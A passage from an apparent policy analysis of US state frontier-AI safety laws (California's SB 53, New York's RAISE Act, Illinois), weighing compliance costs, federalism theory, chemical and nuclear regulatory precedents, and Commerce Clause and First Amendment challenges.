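| Laws so different that no work carries over | $15 million (3%) | $50 million (10%) |

Complying with the laws of ten states costs the smallest developer classed as large between 2% and 10% of its revenue. The cost depends less on the number of laws than on whether the states accept each other's paperwork.

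Developers could realistically need separate audits, because the Illinois audit tests compliance while the federal draft's audit tests whether precautions are adequate. If Michigan passed its audit bill and later states chose among these kinds of audit, an auditor who satisfied one state might not satisfy the next. States could avoid most of this cost by adding a clause that accepts other states' audits. The Illinois act has a provision for equivalent rules, but it covers only federal ones.

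Differing definitions can also add to developers' reporting. If one state lowered its threshold to 10^25 operations, the European Union's figure, the number of covered models would rise from about three to about eighteen, by Epoch AI's May 2026 count. Companies would owe reports on many models that the other states do not cover.

Directly conflicting state rules would cost developers far more than anything in the table. If one state required a developer to train a behavior into its models and another forbade it, the developer would need a second model. In the earlier example, a separate model cost $500 million, which would use up the smaller company's entire annual revenue. Such conflicts are the strongest reason to worry about state regulation of training, but none of the three frontier laws contains one.

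### Published estimates

The only published estimate for one of these laws suggests that $5 million is too high, at least for the paperwork. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several AI chatbots to read the RAISE Act and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, described the first-year work as a full-time job for one employee.

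The first year would cost between $110,000 and $280,000 at $100.61 an hour, the wage that economists working for California assumed for lawyers. It would cost between $1.1 million and $2.8 million at $1,000 an hour, which is closer to what a large law firm charges. Even if all three state laws took the highest number of hours at the higher rate, and nothing written for one could be reused for another, the total would be $8.4 million, or 1.7% of revenue for the smallest developer that counts as large.

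The estimate is weak for three reasons. The chatbots based their answers on the June 2025 draft, which was stricter than the final law. The estimated hours exclude auditors' fees and the cost of testing models. And nobody could check the answers, because no company had yet complied with the law.

Rinehart had tried the method earlier, in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), on a proposed federal rule that would have made companies with very large models or computing clusters report to the Commerce Department every quarter. The department expected up to 15 companies to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the rule, or 333 hours each. ChatGPT estimated 280 hours for the first year, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. Rinehart called all the estimates "heroic" but concluded that official figures may be too low. Three industry groups told the department the same, though they had an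 interest in a high number. The chatbots' answers, like the department's, are estimates rather than measurements.

The much larger sums in the debate come from laws that cover many more businesses. When California extended its privacy rules, the state's economists estimated that a risk assessment would take 120 hours at an average of $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 per business. The first-year total would be $354 million for all 52,326 businesses that might have to do one, but about $54,000 for eight companies. *The Hidden Price Tag of California’s AI Oversight Bill* (2025), also by Rinehart, puts the cost of a bill on automated decisions at $2 million to $6 million per company over ten years. The state's water board feared that bill was broad enough to cover Excel spreadsheets.

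The best-known estimate of the cost of differing state laws is also about privacy. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that often argues for lighter technology regulation, published *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* in 2022. It estimated that if Congress did not act, state privacy laws could cost businesses outside the states that passed them $98 billion to $112 billion a year, or more than $1 trillion over ten years. Small businesses would pay $20 billion to $23 billion of the yearly total.

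ITIF's figure is a projection of the cost if all fifty states passed privacy laws, based on the think tank's own estimates of what such rules cost. It includes lost productivity and less effective advertising as well as compliance work. Those losses arise because privacy laws limit how a business may use data, and the frontier laws contain no comparable limit. Privacy laws also cover huge numbers of ordinary shops and websites. The ITIF study is a fair warning about what fifty differing rules for the whole economy might cost, but its estimate can't be scaled down to three similar rules for a handful of companies.

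All these figures are forecasts. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so developers now know roughly what it costs them. If the burden is as heavy as critics fear, developers could show this by publishing their costs.

### Smaller firms and slower development

Frazier and Thierer argue that a patchwork of state rules is hardest on smaller innovators, who have no legal department to work through the requirements. Large companies can spread a fixed cost over more sales. In the example, the same $6 million is forty times larger relative to sales for the smaller developer. A rule that costs every company the same amount can therefore protect the biggest ones from competition.

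The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues more broadly that the main long-run loss from regulation is its opportunity cost, the products that nobody ever builds. Surveys of compliance departments, it says, can't measure that loss. It cites Colorado's AI Act as an example of a burden on small companies. Dozens of the state's startups and small businesses complained about the law.

The frontier laws are designed to avoid this problem. A company that trains no model above 10^26 operations has no duties under them. *SB 53 FAQs*, which describes an earlier draft of the bill, puts the cost of a training run that large in the high tens of millions of dollars, more than an early-stage startup can afford. Frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt from the heavier duties, including the audits and ownership filings. The federal draft would exempt companies with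 revenue of $50 million or less altogether.

Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, concedes in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* that complying with many states' rules has real costs, but calls them "a rounding error" for the companies that SB 53 covers. He adds that there is no systematic evidence that state AI laws have slowed innovation. The arithmetic supports his claim about cost for a developer that earns $20 billion. The claim is less true of a company just past $500 million that is still losing money, as young AI companies often are, and would have to pay the 1.2% out of investors' funds.

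Smaller companies could come under these laws later, because the threshold is a fixed number of operations and computing keeps getting cheaper. If a qualifying training run costs $80 million now and the price halves every two years, it will cost $10 million in six years, which a well-funded startup can afford. California reviews its definitions every year and could correct for this, but the legislature would have to adopt any change.

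State laws also differ in how clearly they exclude startups that adapt someone else's model. Suppose a startup downloads an open model that took more than 10^26 operations to train and uses a tiny fraction of that computing to specialize it for medical records. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, enough computing to pass the threshold, so their definitions clearly exclude the startup. Illinois left those words out. Its definition probably excludes the startup too, but the startup would have to pay a lawyer to be sure.

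Frazier and Thierer also say that differing state rules slow development, but their main reason, the cost of training a model to two standards, does not apply to the three frontier laws.

Delay could cost far more than paperwork. If a new model adds $1 billion a year to a developer's revenue, each week of delay costs about $19 million, twice the cost of ten near-copies in the example. But the three laws impose no waiting period. A company can publish the required report on the day it releases a model, and the Illinois audit happens once a year, whatever the release schedule.

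The laws could more plausibly slow developers by taking up researchers' time. Few researchers understand the risks of frontier models well enough to write these documents, and writing a second version of the same summary leaves them less time to test models. Cato's point about opportunity cost therefore applies to safety work too, which is a good reason for states to accept each other's forms. New York, Illinois and California could agree on one incident form and one quarterly summary without help from Congress.

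## Whether catastrophic-risk rules suit state experiments

States that require the same report in different formats can agree on one form. A failed safety rule is harder to fix, because the people it fails to protect may live anywhere. Defenders of state experiments usually assume that a bad policy mainly hurts the state that tried it, and that the state can repeal it once the damage shows. Oklahoma's ice licences, for example, had little effect on other states, and Oklahoma could have dropped them in any year. Both assumptions are doubtful for a frontier model, because the same model is used in every state and repealing a law would not reverse an epidemic that the model had helped cause.

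### Rules that are too weak and rules that are too strict

A developer could obey a state's weak rule and still release a model that helps someone make a pathogen that spreads across the country. Nobody could reverse the deaths or, if the developer had published the model's weights, recall the model. But the weak rule would not have created the danger, because no federal statute would have stopped the release without it. Another state could still adopt a stricter rule, which would protect people in both states.

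A weak rule can do harm if it persuades people that the problem is under control. Governor Newsom worried about this false confidence when he vetoed SB 1047. Congress might also feel less need to act if it believed three states had already acted.

If a state's rule delays a useful model by three months and makes nobody safer, most of the loss falls on people who live elsewhere. Repealing the rule would prevent further delays but would not undo the harm already done. Some of that harm could be as irreversible as the harm from an attack, because patients could die before the model helped find a better treatment.

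Brandeis's condition, that a trial should put nobody outside the state at risk, therefore counts mainly against strict state rules, while the fear of irreversible harm counts mainly against weak rules or none. How much weight that fear deserves depends on whether small failures come before large ones. If they do, and the break-in at Hugging Face was an early small failure, a state can begin with a mild rule and tighten it in time. If the first serious failure could itself be the catastrophe, a state that waits for evidence may act too late.

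### Matching the rule-maker to the area affected

In 1972, the economist Wallace Oates set out the standard way of deciding which government should do what. According to *Optimal fiscal federalism*, he argued that a central government tends to provide the same service everywhere, whether or not it suits each place. Local governments can fit the service to the place, but they ignore effects that cross their borders. His "decentralization theorem" holds that local provision is better where no such spillovers exist. A snowy town needs more snowploughs than a desert town, so each should buy its own. But if smoke from one town's incinerator drifts over the next town, the first will probably burn too much.

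Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, propose as a rule of thumb that each issue be left to the most local government that can manage it and bears the full effects of its own policies. They treat the division between state and federal authority as a matter of degree. Most uses of AI, such as software that evaluates mortgage applications, fall in areas that states already know well. They conclude that federal rules make the most sense for the development of large models, which companies sell in one national market.

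Frontier safety is poorly suited to state regulation on both counts in Oates's comparison. Nearly all the effects of a state's rule fall outside the state, and the state has little chance to suit local tastes. Texas can't choose to live with more catastrophic risk than California when both use the same model. State regulation can still offer a chance to learn and a chance that some government acts at all, which Oates's basic comparison leaves out.

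*Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”* (2007), a working paper in public economics, found that larger spillovers do not always strengthen the case for central control. If local governments would provide more of a public good than the central government does, larger spillovers let more people benefit from the extra. For frontier AI, this favors state regulation as long as states require safety work and Congress does not, if that work is worth its cost.

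### A test for when a state decides badly

Let *B* be a rule's benefit to the whole country, measured as the expected harm it prevents, and let *C* be its cost to the country. A rule that cuts the yearly chance of a $15 billion disaster by one percentage point, for example, has a *B* of $150 million a year. The country gains if *B* is greater than *C*. A state that counts only its own residents, who get a share *b* of the benefit and bear a share *c* of the cost, acts if *bB* is greater than *cC*.

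The country should adopt a rule if *B*/*C* is above 1. Dividing both sides by *bC* shows that the state adopts it if *B*/*C* is above *c*/*b*. When *b* equals *c*, the two tests give the same result for every rule, even if 99% of the effects fall outside the state. Spillovers lead to bad decisions when the state's share of the costs is much larger or much smaller than its share of the benefits.

The table gives two invented cases. The state that houses the developers has 12% of the country's people, and so gets about 12% of the safety benefit, but it bears 30% of the cost because it loses wages and tax revenue when the industry slows down. The other state has 5.8% of the people, about New York's share, and bears 2% of the cost.

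| | State that houses the developers | State with few developers |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the country (*B*) | $150 million | $50 million |
| Cost to the country (*C*) | $100 million | $100 million |
| State's share of the benefit (*b*) | 12% | 5.8% |
| State's share of the cost (*c*) | 30% | 2% |
| State's own benefit (*bB*) | $18 million | $2.9 million |
| State's own cost (*cC*) | $30 million | $2 million |
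| What the state does | Declines the rule | Adopts the rule |
| Result for the country | Misses a net gain of $50 million | Suffers a net loss of $50 million |

The state with the developers rejects a good rule because it would act only if the benefit were more than 2.5 times the cost. The state without them adopts a bad rule because it would accept any rule that returned more than about 34 cents for each dollar it cost the country. Its residents gain a net $0.9 million, and everyone else loses $50.9 million.

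A small state can gain too little from a good rule to justify the cost of running a program. A state with 0.2% of the population would get only $300,000 a year from the good rule in the table, which might pay for two officials, so it would do better to let a larger state act. New York and Illinois avoid this problem by charging developers for the cost of their programs. Such fees make it easier for a state without developers to adopt a rule, whether the rule is good or bad.

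### How the test fits the three states

California's record up to 2025 fits the test fairly well. California, where several of the leading developers are based, rejected audits, while Illinois, which has few of those developers, adopted them. The test can also explain why California accepted SB 53. Developers already wrote most of the documents it required, so even a modest safety benefit could be several times the added cost.

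New York does not fit the test, under which a state in its position would have kept the strict early version of the RAISE Act instead of rewriting it to match SB 53. The test treats a state as one person adding up gains and losses, so it does not account for companies that lobby hard because each has a great deal at stake, while each resident has only a little.

The test also seems to predict that dozens of states without developers would have passed strict laws, but only two states besides California have passed any frontier law. Part of the explanation is that *B* should count only what a new law adds. Once California requires safety frameworks, an identical law in Oregon adds almost no safety, so Oregon has little reason to pass one. This doesn't explain why no state required audits before Illinois, since an audit rule would have added something. Party control and the threats in the 2025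 executive order probably help explain that.

California's latest plans are the hardest to explain. In November the governor's office recommended baseline safety standards and a power of emergency shutdown, which would fall mostly on the state's own companies. The summer's break-ins may have raised the state's estimate of *B*. California's politicians may also count people in other states, since Newsom has said he wants to influence policy elsewhere. That would only partly solve the problem, because a state that counted everyone's safety but only its own 30% of the costs would adopt any rule that returned more than 30 cents in benefits for each dollar of total cost.

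A larger weakness is that nobody knows *B*. One legislator may think a rule prevents $5 million of expected harm a year and another $5 billion. The difference between a state's share of the costs and its share of the benefits hardly matters compared with a disagreement that large. A national legislature would weigh everyone's costs and benefits, but it would also have to guess at *B*.

### Chemical plants

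New Jersey's chemical safety law is an example of a state acting first on rare disasters. In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released a toxic gas that killed more than 2,000 people. The following August a leak at a plant in Institute, West Virginia, injured 135. New Jersey, the most densely populated state and one with many chemical plants, responded with the Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act, which took effect in January 1986. The act's findings, preserved in the New Jersey Legislature's *2016 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2016), put preventing releases ahead of cleanup or evacuation.

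The act covers sites that hold more than a threshold amount of an extraordinarily hazardous substance. Robert Shinn, the state's environment commissioner, told a Senate subcommittee that safety experts from the chemical and insurance industries had helped write the rules (Shinn 2001). He said each site had to study every way a release could harm people beyond its fence and quantify the risk. Sites also paid fees based on how far they exceeded the threshold, so they had a reason to store less.

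When the program began in 1988, it covered 575 water treatment plants that each held at least 500 pounds of chlorine. Within three years, 375 of them had cut their stocks below the threshold and another 100 had stopped using chlorine, together 83% of the plants. A plant that keeps 490 pounds is not much safer than one that keeps 500, and smaller stocks can mean more deliveries by truck. Shinn was also praising his own department's program. Even so, New Jersey learned within three years, without waiting for a disaster, that its rule changed what plants did.

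New Jersey could do so because it counted stocks of chlorine instead of accidents. A state could count something similar in frontier AI, such as the employees who can copy a model's weights or the tests a company runs with the safety filters off. But it would have only about eight companies to collect these figures from, compared with 575 plants in New Jersey.

#### What Washington borrowed

Delaware, California and Nevada started programs of their own. In November 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act and ordered two federal rules, one to protect workers and one to protect the public. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued the worker rule. OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992) explains that the agency consulted chemical lists from "various states with regulatory experience", namely Delaware and New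 Jersey, to decide which substances to cover and in what amounts.

OSHA did borrow from the states, but only narrowly. It also used lists from two federal departments, the World Bank, the European Community and a fire safety association. The core of its rule, a management system that requires companies to analyze hazards and control changes, followed the advice of an industry consulting group, and Congress had itself specified fourteen elements. When the White House budget office doubted that the rule would work, OSHA defended its forecast of an 80% drop in injuries from potentially catastrophic incidents by citing the experience of companies, including one whose data suggested a 97.5% reduction. It gave no accident figures from the states.

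Congress did not take the idea for its chemical accident investigation board from a state either. *Clean Air Act Amendments*, a U.S. Senate committee report, models the board on the federal agency that investigates plane crashes. It calls for the board to be independent because an agency that writes rules is slow to admit that its rules were inadequate. Investigating single accidents in depth is a good way to learn when accidents are too rare for statistics to be useful, and none of the three frontier laws creates a body whose main job is to do this.

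The Environmental Protection Agency issued the second rule, and plants had until June 1999 to comply. By that date New Jersey had run its program for more than ten years. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (1996) reused OSHA's prevention requirements for the more dangerous processes. It noted that the four state programs differed from the federal rule and from one another. California's plans were bulky and covered one process at a time, so the agency refused to accept them in place of its own form. Companies there had to write a second document, though the agency expected this to take little time.

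#### Why the division of power worked

Some companies asked the EPA to override the state programs. The agency replied that it could not, because the Clean Air Act lets states be stricter. States could also apply to run the federal program themselves if their rules were at least as strict. New Jersey rewrote its rules to include the federal ones and, according to the New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's *Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act (TCPA) Program*, now carries out both.

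New Jersey kept experimenting after the federal government adopted its rule. After two serious explosions in eight years, the state added reactive chemicals to its list in 2003. A federal safety board had recommended a year earlier that OSHA regulate these chemicals, but EHS Today's *Reactive Chemical Hazards* (2003) reported that neither OSHA nor the EPA had decided whether to do so. New Jersey later required further safety reviews. In Claims Journal's *N.J. Mandates Safety Reviews for Facilities with Hazardous Chemicals* (2008), a chemical industry spokesman said that plants had no trouble complying but spent an "incredible amount of time" documenting things they already considered. AI developers could make the same complaint about safety frameworks.

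All this worked partly because a chemical plant mostly endangers its neighbors. The EPA rule makes each company calculate how far its worst release could travel. If nobody lives within that distance and no recent accident has hurt anyone off the site, the company has very few duties. New Jersey received most of the benefit of its rule and bore much of the cost, so its legislators had good reason to weigh the two properly. Shinn told the senators that New Jersey's level of regulation might not suit states with fewer people and plants, as Oates would have expected.

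States had much less power over the chemicals in transit. Federal transport law bars many state rules that differ from the federal ones, and Shinn complained that nobody could say clearly when a railcar came under New Jersey's control. A frontier developer's offices, test environments and protection of model weights are something like a plant. The model itself is more like the railcar, since it goes everywhere and the people it might harm are not confined to one area.

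### Nuclear power

Congress took the opposite approach with nuclear power. The federal government regulates the radiation hazards of reactors, and states may not add safety rules of their own. Fu and Phillips-Robins attribute this mainly to expertise. Accidents such as a fatal one at an Idaho reactor in 1961 and a partial meltdown in Michigan in 1966 led Congress to create the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors and keeps two inspectors at every commercial site. Few states could afford a comparable staff.

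The Supreme Court considered what power states retained over nuclear plants in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). California had barred new plants until a state commission found that a way existed to dispose of high-level nuclear waste. Two utilities argued that the federal Atomic Energy Act overrode this moratorium, but the Court unanimously upheld it. According to Tarlock, in *California Need Not Go Nuclear*, the Court found that California had acted for economic reasons, since plants with nowhere to send their waste could become very expensive. The federal law would have overridden a moratorium based on safety.

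Reilly, in a law journal article on nuclear energy, reads the decision as giving the federal government exclusive control over safety in building, licensing and operating plants, while leaving states their traditional powers, such as deciding whether they need a new plant and what it may cost customers. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Court also let a claim for damages under state law go ahead after a radiation injury at a federally regulated fuel plant, according to *State regulation of nuclear power and national energy policy*.

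Oddly, California could not order a utility to install a better safety valve, but it could stop the utility from building the reactor if it gave a reason other than safety. Tarlock agreed with the outcome but criticized the Court for giving little useful guidance on preemption. If Congress reserved catastrophic AI risk for federal officials in the same way, states would have an incentive to justify safety rules on other grounds, and judges would have to decide what the legislators' real purpose was. California's suit against OpenAI already relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

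The nuclear example also shows that spillovers alone do not determine whether a risk suits state regulation. A reactor, like a chemical plant, is most dangerous to people nearby, though fallout can travel much farther. Congress let states add to the federal rules for chemical plants but barred them from regulating reactor safety, largely because of the specialized knowledge that reactors require.

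Frontier AI has larger spillovers than either industry and needs at least as much expertise as nuclear power, so the case for federal control looks strong. But reactors already had a federal regulator that could refuse a licence. Federal law gives no agency that power over frontier models, so if Congress excluded the states today, it would copy the nuclear limits on states without the federal licensing that accompanied them. Adding federal licensing would have its own dangers. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that critics blame the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for slowing innovation far more than safety requires. And if a single federal regulator made a mistake, there would be no alternative state rules.

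### Who has the experts and the secrets

The nearest federal equivalent for AI is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute. It evaluates models for national security risks, writes security guidelines and studies the abilities of foreign rivals. According to CSIS, five companies let it test their models before release: Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI.

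Access to classified information matters most in tests for weapons. To judge whether a chatbot's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which details are hard to get right, and the federal government classifies many of them. A state could not publish the test questions, or even explain why a model failed, without risking the harm it wanted to prevent. Staffing is also a problem. If New York's office had $4 million a year, it could hire about twenty specialists at $200,000 each, far less than the leading AI companies pay experienced researchers.

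But the federal agreements are voluntary. After it emerged in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos model could find thousands of software flaws on its own, the White House considered requiring a review before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, spoke of releasing models only after they had been "proven safe". The order issued in June let companies choose whether to take part. The Center cannot make a company cooperate, though it has good testers. California, New York and Illinois can penalize a large developer, but they would struggle to test its model.

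Much of what the states require does not depend on classified knowledge. An official can check whether a company published its risk assessment on time without a security clearance. After the break-in at Hugging Face, a competent security engineer could judge whether OpenAI should have had a second barrier around its test environment. States lack the means to decide how dangerous a model is, so they have good reason not to make rules that depend on that decision.

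### Which rules suit a state trial

A rule suits a state trial if a mistake would do little harm to people elsewhere, the state could reverse it, and state officials can tell whether companies comply. It also helps if the state can learn something within a few years. Frazier (2025), who argued in testimony to a House subcommittee that only the federal government should regulate frontier development, recommends that states test measures that leave the models untouched, such as AI literacy programs, training for users and standards for what state agencies buy. He also wants regular independent evaluations and sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it.

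These are sensible trials, but a state would learn nothing about catastrophic risk from most of them. A literacy course in Ohio can't show whether a developer's test environment is secure. Purchasing standards are more relevant. For example, a state could buy AI services only from developers that have independent audits, and a company that rejected the condition would lose only that state's contracts.

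The table applies the same criteria to the main kinds of frontier rule.

| Rule | Effect on people in other states | Can the state undo a mistake? | What officials need to know | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | Very little | Yes | Employment law | Good |
| Incident reporting | Very little | Yes | Computer security, and how to keep reports secret | Good |
| Disclosure | They can read the documents | Yes, except that published secrets stay public | How to compare a document with a company's conduct | Good |
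| Audits of compliance | A share of the fees, and perhaps a safer model | Yes | Enough to judge the auditors | Fair |
| Release restrictions | A later model, or none | Only for the future | How dangerous a model is | Poor |
| Emergency shutdown | Everyone may lose the service at once | Mostly, by restoring it | How dangerous a model is, within hours | Poor |

Of the catastrophic-risk rules, whistleblower protection suits state experiments best. States have long regulated employment, and this is the one part of the frontier laws that could treat similar people differently. Only California's act lets employees sue over retaliation, so colleagues at the same company could have different rights in San Francisco and New York. If the Californians reported far more problems, that would be some evidence that the right to sue matters, although the numbers will be small and other laws protect some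 of these workers too.

The differing deadlines for incident reports could also let officials compare the early report a company sends New York with the later one it sends California and see what the extra days added. Officials could not do this if companies sent both states the same early report, as their lawyers advise. A report about a weapon or an unfixed flaw should also reach federal officials quickly, but California's law allows its agencies to pass reports on without requiring them to.

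Disclosure rules place little burden on outsiders, and the laws let companies remove sensitive details before they publish. Fu and Phillips-Robins consider transparency a natural subject for a first federal rule but think state experiments with it may be valuable in the near term. The main danger is that a rule could make companies disclose too much, because nobody can make a security weakness secret again once it is public.

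Whether states should experiment with audits is a closer question. If each of eight developers paid $2 million for the Illinois audit, the total would be $16 million a year, so a mistaken requirement would at worst waste that sum and some of the developers' time. The state can also learn without waiting for a catastrophe, by seeing whether auditors find broken promises. This holds only while auditors compare a company's conduct with its own framework. To audit whether the precautions are adequate, they would have to judge how dangerous the model is, which federal testers are better placed to do.

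With release restrictions, the possible losses are much larger. If a new model adds $1 billion a year to a developer's revenue, as assumed earlier, a rule that delayed eight developers' models by four weeks would postpone about $600 million in sales, nearly all of it outside any one state. A state would be deciding for the whole country on evidence it may not be allowed to see. The restriction might still be right, since preventing one disaster could be worth far more than avoiding the delay. But higher stakes strengthen the case for leaving the decision to someone accountable to everyone it affects.

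An emergency shutdown would be even more disruptive while it lasted. A developer that earns $20 billion a year would lose about $160 million in sales in three days, and hospitals and businesses that rely on the model would lose more. The order would also not affect copies that thieves or the developer had already distributed. Yet a shutdown is easier to reverse than a refusal to act, because the company can restore the service within hours if the alarm was false. The federal export control directive on two of Anthropic's models relied on a power over foreign access, not a general power to shut down a model. Until Congress creates a general power, a state order that lapsed after 72 hours unless a court extended it would limit the harm from a false alarm.

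## How far courts and the executive branch can limit state laws

Even if California should have the power to shut down a model, the Constitution might not allow it. The Constitution also limits milder state laws, and since December 2025 the Trump administration has tried to use those limits against state laws without waiting for Congress. As of early December 2026, there was no sign of a lawsuit against SB 53, and the New York and Illinois acts had not yet taken effect. The best evidence of how the three laws would fare in court therefore comes from cases about other state rules.

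### The dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. The Supreme Court has long read this as also barring states from unduly restricting interstate trade. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause because it applies even where Congress has passed no law. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) explains how judges apply it.

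A state may not favor its own businesses over those of other states. If Wisconsin taxed only milk from Minnesota, a court would almost certainly strike down the tax. It would survive only if Wisconsin showed that the tax served a legitimate local purpose that no even-handed rule could achieve.

Most state laws treat local and outside businesses alike and face a more lenient test, named after *Pike v. Bruce Church, Inc.* (1970). Courts uphold such a law unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

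In some older decisions, the Court also struck down laws that in effect controlled business in other states, for example by stopping companies from charging lower prices there. Some lawyers concluded from these decisions that a state could not regulate beyond its borders (extraterritorially), even if it treated everyone alike.

### What the Court decided about pork

In November 2018 California voters approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale of whole pork from pigs kept in spaces too small for them to lie down or turn around freely. The ban applies to pork sold in California even if the farm is in another state. California imports most of its pork, so farmers in other states would bear most of the cost. The National Pork Producers Council and the American Farm Bureau Federation sued, but conceded that the law burdened California farmers just as much. They argued mainly for an "almost per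 se" rule, which would nearly always strike down state laws that in practice control commerce elsewhere.

The lower courts dismissed the case, and the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). All nine justices rejected the automatic rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the older cases concerned states that had deliberately disadvantaged out-of-state competitors. The proposed rule would have put in doubt many ordinary state laws that affect what people do in other states.

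The justices split on the producers' other argument, that the law failed the *Pike* test. The producers had to persuade a majority that they had plausibly alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce, and that judges could weigh this burden against the law's benefits.

| Justices | Substantial burden? | Could judges weigh it? | Result they favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss |
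| Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Yes | Dismiss |
| Barrett | Yes | No | Dismiss |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Send back for weighing |

Five justices accepted the claim of a burden and six agreed that judges can do the weighing, but the producers lost because only four accepted both.

Gorsuch saw no substantial burden because farmers could change all their pens, keep a separate herd for California or stop selling there. He also thought judges have no way to compare farmers' costs with voters' moral objection to cruelty. Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought the size of California's market left farmers little real choice.

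Lawyers draw different lessons from this. *Could Texas Ban the Sale of Union-Made Goods?* (2023), a note from the law firm Venable, stresses that the argument against balancing did not win a majority. The Congressional Research Service expects that challengers will in practice have to allege discrimination before a judge will do any balancing. Effects outside the state can no longer invalidate a law by themselves, but Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for four justices, suggested that "sweeping" effects might still count in the balancing.

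### SB 53 under the same tests

SB 53 doesn't discriminate against other states. It imposes the same duties on developers in San Francisco and Austin, and several of the companies that bear its costs are Californian. New York and Illinois have few frontier developers, so companies based elsewhere bear nearly all the cost of their laws. That alone is unlikely to make the laws discriminatory, since out-of-state farmers also bore most of the cost of Proposition 12.

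SB 53 is worded more broadly than the pork law in one respect. Proposition 12 covers only pork sold in California, while SB 53, unlike New York's act, requires no connection to the state. A foreign developer with no American customers could fairly object, but a judge could exempt that company and leave the law in force for everyone else.

The *Pike* test is harder to apply, because it compares the burden on interstate commerce with the benefits inside the state. Suppose that eight developers each spend $5 million a year to comply with SB 53, or $40 million in all, and that the law cuts the yearly chance of a $15 billion disaster by one percentage point. The country avoids $150 million a year in expected harm, but Californians, with about 12% of the population, avoid only $18 million. A judge who counted only the benefit to Californians could strike down the law, even though its national benefit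 is nearly four times its cost. A judge who assumed a disaster ten times as large would put California's benefit at $180 million and could uphold the law. Nobody knows which estimate of the disaster's size is closer, which is a good argument for Gorsuch's view that judges should not weigh these costs and benefits.

A challenge to SB 53 would probably fail before a court weighed the law's burden against its benefits, because $5 million is a small burden for companies of this size. The proposals the governor's office published in November are more vulnerable. If California ordered a company to switch off a model that people in Ohio depend on, the company could cite that as a good example of the "sweeping" effects Roberts had in mind.

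*Ross* also left open what happens when two states impose conflicting requirements. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Court struck down an Illinois rule that required curved mudguards on trucks, partly because Arkansas required straight ones. A developer facing conflicting state requirements for training could rely on *Bibb*, but the three frontier laws contain no such conflict.

### Frazier's argument that models differ from pork

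Frazier argues that *Ross* does not protect state laws on how companies develop frontier models. Proposition 12, the California pork law upheld in *Ross*, did not force farmers in other states to change their whole way of working, and it did not change the pork itself. Frazier reasons that a developer can't afford to build a separate model for one state, so a state rule on training would change the model everyone uses and might deny the whole country a product because of one state's preferences.

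Legally, this argument applies fairly well to a rule on training. Five justices thought pig farmers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden even though they could build separate pens, and a company that had to train a second model would have a stronger case. Six justices thought judges could weigh such a burden against a law's benefits. But the state would have a better defense than California had for its pork law, because a judge can compare money with expected deaths more easily than with the moral value of roomier pens.

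The argument is much weaker against SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure. A developer can comply without changing how it trains its model or making a separate version for California.

Frazier also appeals to the equality of the states, writing that at the founding Virginia had about a fifth of the country's people but no more authority over national matters than Delaware. California could reply that its legal powers today are no greater than Delaware's. Delaware could enact the same law, and developers would have good reason to comply, because writing the documents costs less than leaving even a small market.

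In an essay for The Regulatory Review, Frazier treats legislators' talk of protecting the whole country as a tacit admission that they mean to regulate beyond their borders. That may well be so, but the dormant Commerce Clause mainly forbids protectionism, and a legislator who wants to keep Texans safe is not trying to take business from Texas. Frazier names other clauses that might contain a ban on extraterritorial laws, including one that requires states to respect each other's laws and judgments. Kavanaugh raised the same clauses in *Ross*, but no majority has adopted that argument, and Frazier concedes that scholars and courts have not agreed on where the ban comes from.

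### Free speech and compelled disclosure

SB 53's reliance on disclosure helps it under the Commerce Clause but exposes it to a First Amendment challenge. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, and companies have used it to challenge disclosure laws.

xAI, which now operates as SpaceXAI, is making that argument against another California law, AB 2013. It requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compels speech, destroys the value of trade secrets and is too vague. According to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), the trial judge refused to suspend the law during the case because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western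 states. The judges heard the appeal on 18 November and had published no decision ten days later, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported.

The outcome will depend largely on how strict a test the judges choose. Under *strict scrutiny*, a state must show that it has a compelling reason for the law and that the law is narrowly tailored to it. Few laws survive this test. *Intermediate scrutiny* requires the law to directly advance a substantial interest. California wants an even more lenient test that would require only a reasonable basis for the rule.

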